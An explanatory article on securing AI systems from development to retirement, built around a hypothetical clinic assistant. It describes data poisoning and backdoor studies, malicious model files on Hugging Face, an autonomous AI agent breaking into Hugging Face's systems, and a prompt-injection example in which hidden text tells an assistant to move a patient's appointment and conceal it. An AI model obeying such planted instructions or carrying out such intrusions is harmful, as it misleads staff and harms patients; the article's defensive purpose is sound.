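# Cybersecurity of AI systems from development to retirement

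## The parts of an AI system and the stages of its life

The cybersecurity of AI systems means protecting AI models, and the data, software, accounts and machines around them, from theft, tampering and disruption. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), an international vocabulary standard, defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as text, forecasts or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. Many such systems now run on large language models, which generate text. A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Engineers store the weights in files, and a copy saved at one point during or after training is called a checkpoint.

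Attackers can target an AI system during development, while it is in use, after its supplier ends support and after its owner switches it off. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve earlier security frameworks and finds only two that extend to decommissioning. Yet a retired system can leave behind old weights from which someone may extract data, access keys that still work, and a model name that a stranger can claim.

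### A clinic's assistant as an example

A hypothetical clinic wants an AI assistant to help with its letters and appointments. Its engineers download a model with 8 billion parameters (here, another word for weights). The model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy. The engineers fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, more specialised collection, in this case 50,000 letters about the clinic's patients. They also attach a document index, a searchable store of guidelines and patient notes. When someone asks a question, software finds the relevant passages in the index and copies them into the model's input. The assistant has an account on the booking system so that it can move appointments, and a bedside device runs a compressed copy of the model in case the network fails.

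The fine-tuned model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a common format, and the bedside copy takes up 4 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. Either fits on a cheap USB stick, so anyone who can read the file can carry away everything the model learned from the letters.

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, sorts the people and organisations around an AI system by role in EN 304 223, its standard for securing such systems. The clinic holds several of these roles. It is a developer because it adapted a model, a system operator because it runs one, and a data custodian because it controls who may use the letters. Staff and patients who type to the assistant are end-users. The company that trained the original model is also a developer, and the clinic may never have had contact with it. Batzolis and colleagues see this as a general problem, because whoever deploys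 a model is responsible for its behaviour in use but typically has little insight into the decisions that shaped it.

### Assets and the ways to lose them

An asset is anything in an AI system worth protecting. Lists of assets have grown as AI systems have taken on more work. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), written for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sorts assets into data, models, artefacts such as governance policies, people, processes and tools. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says AI supply chains generally rest on computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. Neither scheme has a separate category for access keys.

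In December 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). Inside Privacy's summary, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an inventory that includes models, keys, agents (AI systems that act through other software) and data, along with their integrations and permissions. A model that only answers questions has little use for a key, but an assistant that manages a clinic's appointments has one, and whoever holds that key can move appointments without touching the model.

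ETSI likewise requires an inventory that covers the connections between assets. An engineer who lists "the model" but not the booking account attached to it will probably forget the account when the model is retired.

Security engineers describe what an owner can lose under three properties. Confidentiality holds while only authorised people can read an asset. Integrity holds while nobody has altered it without authority, and availability while it works when someone needs it. Polemi and Praça apply all three to every layer of an organisation's computing, from physical equipment up to users. For the clinic they come to this:

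| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders read patients' letters | Malicious examples change what the model learns (data poisoning) | Engineers cannot retrain the model or trace a fault |
| Weights and checkpoints | A thief runs the model without the clinic's controls and searches it for patient data | The model gains hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off (a backdoor) | The assistant stops until engineers restore or retrain it |
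| Prompts and settings | Attackers learn which rules they have to get round | A changed instruction removes a safeguard | The assistant runs without its rules, or not at all |
| Code and libraries | Attackers study private code for flaws | A doctored library runs an attacker's commands | A missing library prevents a restart |
| Stored context (index, conversation records) | One patient's notes reach another patient | False passages steer the answers | Answers lack the relevant facts |
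| Credentials | A stranger acts as the assistant in the booking system | An attacker widens the account's permissions | The assistant cannot reach the bookings |
| Hardware | A finder reads data off a lost device | Altered components change what the device computes | The model has nothing to run on |

Integrity is especially hard to check in weights because a tampered number looks like any other. ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one weight is altered. The clinic can therefore use the hash to confirm that it downloaded the file its supplier released, but not to check whether the supplier trained the model on poisoned data.

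Availability can also conflict with confidentiality. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, which for the clinic means keeping earlier checkpoints. Each checkpoint made after fine-tuning began is another file that may contain traces of the letters.

### How a model differs from ordinary software

Much of the clinic's system is ordinary software, so ordinary security applies to it. Polemi and Praça recommend adding AI security to an organisation's existing practice, which seems right for the servers, accounts and libraries, but the weights are harder to secure this way.

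A programmer who wants an appointment system to refuse double bookings writes a rule, and a colleague can read it. Nobody writes the rules in a model. Training software measures the model's error on a batch of examples, calls that error *L*, and works out for each weight *w* how *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

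*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. The software repeats this many times. One patient's letter leaves its influence as tiny shifts across a great many of the 8 billion numbers, and a malicious letter does the same. An inspector who opens the file finds no line about diagnoses.

For the same reason, nobody can repair a flaw in the weights line by line. The clinic's engineers can retrain on clean data, train further against the fault, go back to an earlier checkpoint or put a filter around the model. The first three can change behaviour unrelated to the fault, and a filter leaves the fault in place. ETSI allows for this by saying that developers must supply security updates "where possible" and have contingency plans for cases where they cannot. Developers should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. ETSI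 warns that they will probably discover poisoned training data only after training, if they discover it at all. Batzolis and colleagues place the least reversible security decisions in the model-building stages, and say that controls added at deployment are seldom enough to undo a compromise made there.

Attackers can also reach a model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in its input that make it act against its operator's wishes. In the indirect form, the instructions are inside a document that the index has taken in, such as a referral letter. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), written partly to feed into ETSI's standard, lists indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and differences in how operators manage data among the features that set AI apart from other software.

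The last difference is that weights may contain training data. A fine-tuned model may retain pieces of the letters it was trained on, which researchers call memorization, whereas a booking program does not normally contain the records its programmers tested it on. ETSI recommends that threat assessments cover model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive facts about training data from a model's outputs.

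### Three places where information stays behind

Retained memory is any information about data, users or the model that persists after it was meant to be removed. It can persist in weights, stored records and hardware, and removing it from one of these does little to remove it from the other two.

Suppose a patient asks the clinic to remove a letter, and a clerk deletes it from the training folder. This does not change the model's fine-tuned weights. If the weights contain part of the letter, the checkpoints and the compressed copy of the model at the bedside may contain it too. Removing the letter's influence would require changing the model.

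Stored records are the files and databases that a running system fills: conversation logs, the document index, notes an agent keeps between sessions, and backups. The letter may be in the index and also in a log from the day the assistant quoted it. Ordinary deletion works for these records, provided that somebody knows about every copy.

Chips, drives and other devices can keep physical traces of data after the data is deleted or the power goes off. This is called data remanence. If the clinic deletes every file on the bedside device and then sells it, a buyer with the right tools could still recover some of the files.

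Some standards and guidance distinguish retiring an AI system from retiring its data. In ISO/IEC 8183 (2024), a standard on the data life cycle for AI, decommissioning data is one stage, which covers secure deletion, archiving and reuse. Decommissioning the system is the next stage, and it covers disposal regardless of what happened to the data. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's guidance, *Decommission*, also distinguishes taking a whole system out of service from retiring its data, models or infrastructure. Weights are hard to classify as either data or system because they are part of the system and may also be a copy of the patients' information. A clinic that treats them only as part of the system may never check what they contain.

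### Stages of life

The UK government acknowledges in its code that international frameworks differ on what makes up the AI life cycle. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the life cycle as the evolution of a system from conception through retirement and divides it into eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. ETSI uses only five phases (design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life) and puts the word "secure" in front of each name.

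ETSI adopted EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), on 8 December 2025. A note in its introduction matches its phases to ISO/IEC's life cycle stages. Secure design and secure development both fall under design and development. Secure deployment corresponds to deployment, secure maintenance to operation and monitoring, and secure end of life to retirement.

That leaves four ISO/IEC stages with no matching ETSI stage, but the difference is mostly in the labels, because ETSI's requirements cover some of the same work. ETSI asks for a security assessment as part of deciding whether to create a system, which falls under inception. It puts pre-release testing under secure development, where ISO/IEC would call it verification and validation. Monitoring a model's performance over time resembles continuous validation, and testing again after a major update resembles re-evaluation.

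A more serious omission is that neither division has a stage for obsolescence, when a system is still in use but its performance, support or defences no longer match its surroundings. If the supplier drops the clinic's model and the clinic keeps using it, the system formally remains in operation or maintenance, although hardly anyone is left to maintain it. End of life also gets little coverage, with one of ETSI's 13 principles and two of its 72 provisions.

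### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Batzolis and colleagues divide the life of an AI system according to how it could be attacked, whereas most frameworks follow the order in which engineers work. They ask who could attack at a given point, which assets are exposed, and what form of access leads to those assets, including the level of privilege and the login checks involved. A new stage begins where at least one of the answers changes enough to alter the security concerns. This produces 32 stages: six for data, nine for building the model, five for distribution and twelve for application, the last of which is decommissioning.

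The worked example separates two kinds of training that other frameworks often merge. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of an instruction and a good response. The people who assemble the pairs can poison them by adding malicious instructions. In preference training, people rank alternative answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the main model towards answers that score well. The likely attackers here are the people who rank answers or train the reward model, and they can corrupt the rankings or plant a backdoor in the reward model. An auditor who checked only the instruction pairs would miss these attacks. The clinic does only supervised fine-tuning, but it inherits whatever preference training its supplier did.

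The rule's designers acknowledge that it is a heuristic. They derived the stages by analysing earlier literature, have not yet tested them against a systematic collection of attacks, and accept that the boundaries could be drawn differently. Thirty-two stages is a lot for a clinic, and they suggest that organisations can begin with the four layers alone.

The same work sorts attackers into four classes according to their access:

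- External adversaries have no legitimate access and work through indirect channels. One might plant poisoned pages on the web, which the developer of the clinic's original model then collects as training data.
- Insiders hold privileged access to material under development, like a contractor who labels the clinic's letters.
- Supply-chain intermediaries control assets on their way from developer to user. Some run infrastructure such as the hub that hosts the download, and others maintain the software libraries that the assistant depends on.
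- End users have valid accounts and attack through the normal interface, for instance a patient who talks the assistant into showing someone else's appointment.

End users need separate treatment because they are already inside the perimeter defences. The remaining defences are checking inputs, filtering outputs and limiting what the assistant may do. Some people do not fit neatly into one class, however. Someone who hides instructions in a referral letter has no account, but their text reaches the model much as an end user's would. A former engineer whose key still works has an insider's access despite having left the job, and such cases become more common once a system is retired.

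Applied to the clinic, the rule shows the weights passing from one set of hands to another at every stage:

| ISO/IEC stage | ETSI phase | The clinic's exposed assets | Who might reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Secure design, secure development | Downloaded weights, 50,000 letters, training code and libraries, checkpoints | Insiders, the model hub, library maintainers, outsiders who poisoned the original training data |
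| Deployment | Secure deployment | Fine-tuned weights, prompts and settings, new booking credentials, the bedside copy | Insiders, suppliers of software and updates |
| Operation and monitoring | Secure maintenance | Running model, document index, conversation logs, live booking credentials, bedside device | End users, outsiders whose documents enter the index, suppliers of updates |
| Retirement | Secure end of life | Old weights and checkpoints, logs and backups, forgotten credentials, the device's storage | Former staff, buyers of used equipment, anyone who finds a key that still works |

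## Poisoned data and tampered models during development

An attacker can change a model before its release by altering its training data or the trained model's files. Altering the data takes less access, because developers collect much of it from public websites where anyone can post. To alter the files, an attacker needs a way into the developer's machines, the software libraries the developer uses, or the hub where other people download the finished model. A clinic faces both risks if it takes a model that strangers trained on data it has never seen and trains it further on its own letters.

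### Poison, backdoors and honest mistakes

Data poisoning, the planting of malicious training examples, sometimes just makes a model worse. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the example of label flipping, where the attacker swaps correct labels for wrong ones and overall performance drops. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model otherwise works as well as before, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor. Someone who can write to the weights file could also plant one by training the model a little further.

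Training data also contains plenty of accidental errors. If the clinic's scanner garbles a word in one letter out of a hundred, each garbled letter pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and the pushes largely cancel out. But fifty letters that pair the same odd phrase with the same wrong advice all push the same way. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that large models tolerate a lot of random noise, while a tiny amount of deliberately chosen noise can produce targeted mistakes. An accidental error repeated across letters, such as a wrong dose in a template, would also push one way, but it would keep turning up in ordinary use and a clinician would probably catch it.

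### The 250-document study

For years, researchers measured poisoned data as a share of the training data. This made large models seem safe, because developers train them on more text, and an attacker would have to plant a huge number of documents to make up even a small share of it.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the share of poisoned training data matters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. It trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The team scattered 100,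 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. To test this, the team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how improbable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

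One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 worked at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The amount of clean text made little difference, even though the largest model had read over 20 times as much of it as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. For the smallest model the share is

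420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 = 0.000035, or 0.0035%

and the same sum for the largest gives a figure about 22 times lower:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents an attacker would need if the threshold were 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

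Earlier experiments had poisoned 0.1% of the training data. If an attacker had to poison that share, they would need more documents for a larger model, which trains on more text. But if 250 documents are enough at either model size, the extra text doesn't protect the model, and it gives the attacker more places to plant them. A likely reason the number stays the same is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned data.

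In the same study, the team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model the same size as the clinic's, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. The clinic has 50,000 letters, which is within that range, so it could not rely on the genuine letters to dilute poisoned ones.

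The main experiments used a very simple backdoor that made models produce gibberish, which does limited harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as inserting flaws into code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The team also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a side experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened under further training on clean text.

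### Getting poison into a training set

Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited less by the number of documents than by the difficulty of getting any into a training set. In 2023, attackers could cheaply get images into some training sets by buying expired domain names. These datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, so whoever buys an expired domain can serve different pictures from the old addresses.

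Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of image links. They bought several expired domains, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, they altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

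"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes a similar weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes copies of itself on a regular schedule for others to reuse. If someone makes a malicious edit just before an article is copied, the edit stays in that copy even if volunteers remove it from the live site minutes later. The paper estimates that an attacker could have reached 6.5% of English articles this way. It suggests holding each copy back for a day or so, so that volunteers' corrections can be included.

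Maintainers have since partly closed the image loophole. Six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. LAION (2024) reissued its largest list as Re-LAION-5B after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in the original. Entries in its lists pair an address with a hash, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. But three datasets released after the attack became public had no hashes.

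Checking hashes also discards many harmless pictures, because a picture that a website has resized fails the check as a poisoned one would. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file.

Text collected fresh from the web has no trusted earlier version to compare it with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They simulated this on stored copies of web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, the software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality:

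0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To plant 250 poisoned documents successfully, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013), which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. This estimate is less reliable than it seems because it combines figures for two kinds of poison. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens and ended in gibberish, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would create a backdoor.

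Some people already feed bad data to AI companies on purpose. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI use against the programs that collect web pages for training. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. The other two trap these programs in endless mazes of generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They also found one maze page, captured in early 2025, in the published training dataset FineWeb.

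A public filtering process for code passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's samples, compared with 95.0% of genuine code, even though 66.5% of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Filters of this kind check what code looks like, not whether it is correct. Tools like Poison Fountain are meant to spoil training data in general rather than plant a backdoor, and finding their documents in a dataset does not show that a model trained on it was damaged.

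### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After a model's general training, developers usually train it further on more carefully chosen data, through instruction tuning and other steps. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes the effects of poisoned data. They added text that favoured one company over a rival to the initial training data, then tuned the models on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias. A model with 709 million kept less than 15%, which suggests that further training removes the effects of poisoning more easily in larger models.

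Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that larger models retained a backdoor better. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, an agent might run a command the attacker had chosen. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the 600-million-parameter agent. With the other trigger, the larger agent did so on 10.5% of requests.

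The two groups planted different things and measured them differently, so they may not actually disagree about size. Settling this would take tests on larger models. Neither result shows that 250 documents would be enough for a dangerous backdoor. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When they cut this to 2,500, the less effective trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. A small fixed number of poisoned documents can make a newly trained model produce gibberish, but evidence so far suggests that an attacker who wants to control an agent needs many more.

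### Tampering with finished models

Loading a model can run a program as well as read data. Files in Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, can contain commands that run as soon as someone opens the file. A download may also include program files alongside the weights, with settings that point the loading software to them.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a November 2026 case on Hugging Face, a hub where many developers publish open-weight models. The security company JFrog found a supposed version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that was really a program for stealing passwords and keys. An AI agent had built the program and run it on its own machine, which exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories (project folders) involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

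In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, published a month earlier, Antipov (2026) reported a wave of look-alike models on the same hub, including a popular one that contained no neural network. Flaws in the hub's software add to the risk. In June, Underhill (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* that one such flaw let malicious models run code.

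The clinic's bedside device would probably use a GGUF file, the usual format for running language models on a local machine. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the larger of two campaigns, the attackers hid a program for controlling Windows computers remotely at the end of the file, which loading software does not read. Days later they changed the chat template, a short script that formats each conversation as input for the model. The model then began outputting instructions for users to run a command that unpacked the hidden program, although the attackers had not needed to change its weights.

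Five repositories are a tiny proportion of more than three million, but the count covers only one file format, and Hugging Face had already taken down the repositories that JFrog found. The number of people affected may be lower than 2,428, since one person can download a file several times.

A compromised library can do more damage than a bad model file because it runs with the same access as the program that uses it. At the clinic, a compromised training library could copy the letters, steal the booking key or change the weights just before saving them. Batzolis and colleagues point out that updates spread automatically, often without review, so a previously safe library can become unsafe.

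A malicious dataset can also compromise the machine that processes it. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Elastic, a security software company, the attack began with a dataset that exploited the program reading it, first to expose files and then to run code. The agent then collected credentials and moved to other groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) acknowledged access to some internal datasets and credentials but reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company also said its software supply chain was clean. This was a serious near miss, because an intruder who could replace public models or datasets would reach everyone who downloads them.

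Compression can also expose behaviour that testers missed. To shrink a model, software rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Two bytes can represent 65,536 values and half a byte only 16, so thousands of original values may round to the same compressed weight. Rounding always changes a model's behaviour a little, and an attacker can prepare the weights so that it changes in a particular way. Batzolis and colleagues cite research on models that seem harmless at full precision and behave differently once compressed. If the clinic's engineers test only the 16-gigabyte model, they could miss tampering that takes effect in the 4-gigabyte copy used at the bedside. Engineers also sometimes merge models by averaging their weights to combine their strengths, and the result can inherit a backdoor from any of them.

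### What each check proves

The clinic can run several checks before it puts the assistant into use, starting with provenance records, which show where each dataset and model came from and who changed it. The clinic can keep these records itself for the letters, but it depends on the supplier for the original model, and labels can be misleading. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports research by the technology company Cisco on how a country-of-origin label can hide the older models that a product builds on. A provenance record also doesn't prove that the history it contains is true. Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker who can edit the record can disguise poisoned data. A very detailed record may also reveal too much about the developer's systems to outsiders.

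A matching hash confirms that the clinic has the file its supplier released, but it doesn't rule out problems that were already in the file at release. The clinic should get the hash from somewhere other than the download page, since an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

Digital signatures address that weakness. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. As long as the private key has not leaked, a valid signature shows who released the model, but not that the model is free of backdoors. A developer who had unknowingly trained on poisoned documents would sign the model in good faith, and the people behind the GGUF campaign could have put a valid signature on theirs. Many models have no signature, which Batzolis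 and colleagues attribute to the lack of a widely adopted standard.

A component inventory, often called an AI bill of materials, lists the models, datasets and libraries that went into a system. It is most useful after something goes wrong. For example, if one version of a library is found to contain malicious code, a clinic using the system can look up whether and where it uses that version. The list should give each component's version and hash as well as its name, because strangers can take over names that their owners have abandoned. An inventory does not prove that any item on it is safe, and suppliers can forge one.

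Software can also inspect a model file without running the model. Düzgün's free tool looks for hidden data and suspicious chat templates in GGUF files, then builds a clean copy with the same weights. The loading software for Safetensors, another common format, offers some protection by rejecting files with unexplained extra data, but the chat templates are in a separate file and need their own check. These checks cover only the packaging, not what the model has learned.

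The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour. Standard capability tests are little use. On the tests that Hu and colleagues ran after the first round of training, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, is better suited, but testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases. Testers may therefore find a fault this way, but they can't rule out faults on inputs they haven't tried.

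Testers are more likely to find a trigger if it is something ordinary. Hu and colleagues had the most success with a trigger that comes up naturally in a target's everyday work. Such a trigger is worse for the victim, but it gives the clinic a reason to test with its own real requests as well as a supplier's standard set. Researchers have also developed methods that examine the weights directly for signs of poisoning, using a small set of clean examples.

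Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the finished system can do. They suggest running it in an isolated environment, giving it as few permissions as possible and asking a person to approve risky actions. If the clinic's assistant can move appointments but not cancel them, a backdoor cannot make it delete a week of bookings, though it could still make it put false information in a patient's letter.

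## Hostile inputs and stolen models during use

Once the clinic switches its assistant on, unvetted people can send text to the model, and its weights are in the memory of a networked machine. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, describes deployed models as prime targets because of these new connections. An attacker can steer the model through its inputs without changing any weights, or try to steal a copy of it.

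### Evasion and prompt injection

An evasion input is one that someone has adjusted, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose the clinic also used a model to sort scanned letters into urgent and routine. Training reduces the model's error *L* by adjusting the weights. An attacker can leave the weights alone, work out how *L* would change with each pixel of the scan, and move every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error:

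*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *ε* × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

*x* is the brightness of a pixel, and *ε* is a step too small for a person to notice. "Sign" means that the attacker uses only the direction of the change, up or down. Together, thousands of these steps can make the model sort an urgent letter as routine. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate them. If the sorting model was built on an open-weight model, an attacker could use the public copy for the calculation, and the resulting inputs often fool the fine-tuned version too.

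Assistants that work with text are more exposed to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls an attack direct when a user tries to override instructions from the developer or operator. For example, a patient might tell the clinic's assistant to ignore its rules and list tomorrow's appointments. An indirect injection comes from a third party, and the user may not know it is there.

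### A referral letter with hidden instructions

Someone could send the clinic a referral letter with an instruction below the signature, in white type on a white background, for any AI assistant to move another patient's appointment and not mention it. Staff would see a normal letter and file it, but the indexing software would extract all the text, whatever its colour.

A week later, a receptionist asks the assistant to summarise the referral. The software finds the letter and copies it into the model's input, after the clinic's instructions and the receptionist's question. The model produces a summary and a request to the booking system to move the appointment. The assistant's credentials are valid, so the booking system makes the change and logs it as a permitted action by an authorised account. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, the instruction could also end up in those notes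 and take effect again after someone deletes the letter.

Ordinary software has a good answer to a similar problem. A well-written program sends a database its command and the customer's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has only one channel. The clinic's rules, the question and the letter all become a single sequence of tokens, from which the model calculates

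P(next token | all tokens so far)

Developers put markers between the parts of the input and train the model to give less weight to instructions inside documents. But the model processes the markers as tokens, like the rest of the input. The training makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but no code prevents it from doing so. Instructions and information are also hard to separate in the clinic's work. A genuine referral may ask for a scan within two weeks, and a useful assistant should sometimes act on that request.

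The harm the letter can do depends on what the assistant's account allows. An agent has excessive permissions if it can do more than its job requires. The receptionist was asking about one patient, so the assistant didn't need to be able to move anyone else's appointment at that moment.

### How often injections succeed

Developers publish success rates for these attacks in system cards, which describe how a new model performed in safety tests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Gray Swan, an outside security company, tried 1,810 selected attacks that used planted text to try to make the model steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, hides attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

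The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure for direct attacks comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's direct attacks | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's indirect attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% | 8.5% |
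| PromptArmor's office tasks | 33.3% | 7.6% |

Astra did better than Sol on every test, but its results varied widely between testers. Attacks succeeded about 36 times as often in PromptArmor's office tasks as in OpenAI's indirect test. As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages are the share of attempts that worked in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

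1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.21% and 15 attempts, this comes to 3.1%. Gray Swan's figure is 8.5%, so its attacks were probably also stronger than OpenAI's.

Real attempts are not independent, though. VentureBeat reported February 2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The formula would have predicted that rate after only eight attempts, which suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed all 200 times in others. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. A clinic therefore learns little from a supplier's coding result and would do better to test the assistant on the clinic's own letters, connected to a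 copy of its booking system.

Attack success rates varied widely by model in PromptArmor's tests, from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. PromptArmor promotes the benchmark on its high success rates, so it had a reason to choose attacks that work, but every model faced the same test. Newer models aren't always safer. Attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 50.0% against the later Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes it as the company's most robust so far on an external test of indirect injection. In PromptArmor's tests, attacks still succeeded 10.0% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.2.

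Models with similar safety scores can also behave differently in ways that matter to users. Reco, a security vendor, found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. When Opus 4.8 spotted a planted instruction, it explained the problem. An empty reply would stop the attack on the clinic, but the receptionist wouldn't know that something was wrong with the letter.

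### Stealing the weight files

Someone who copies a model's weight files can run the model without paying to train it. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), they need only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

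The owner also can't monitor their requests or close their account, and they can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. They can calculate evasion inputs on the exact weights the owner is still using. In the clinic's case, they can also search the model for traces of patients' letters for as long as they like.

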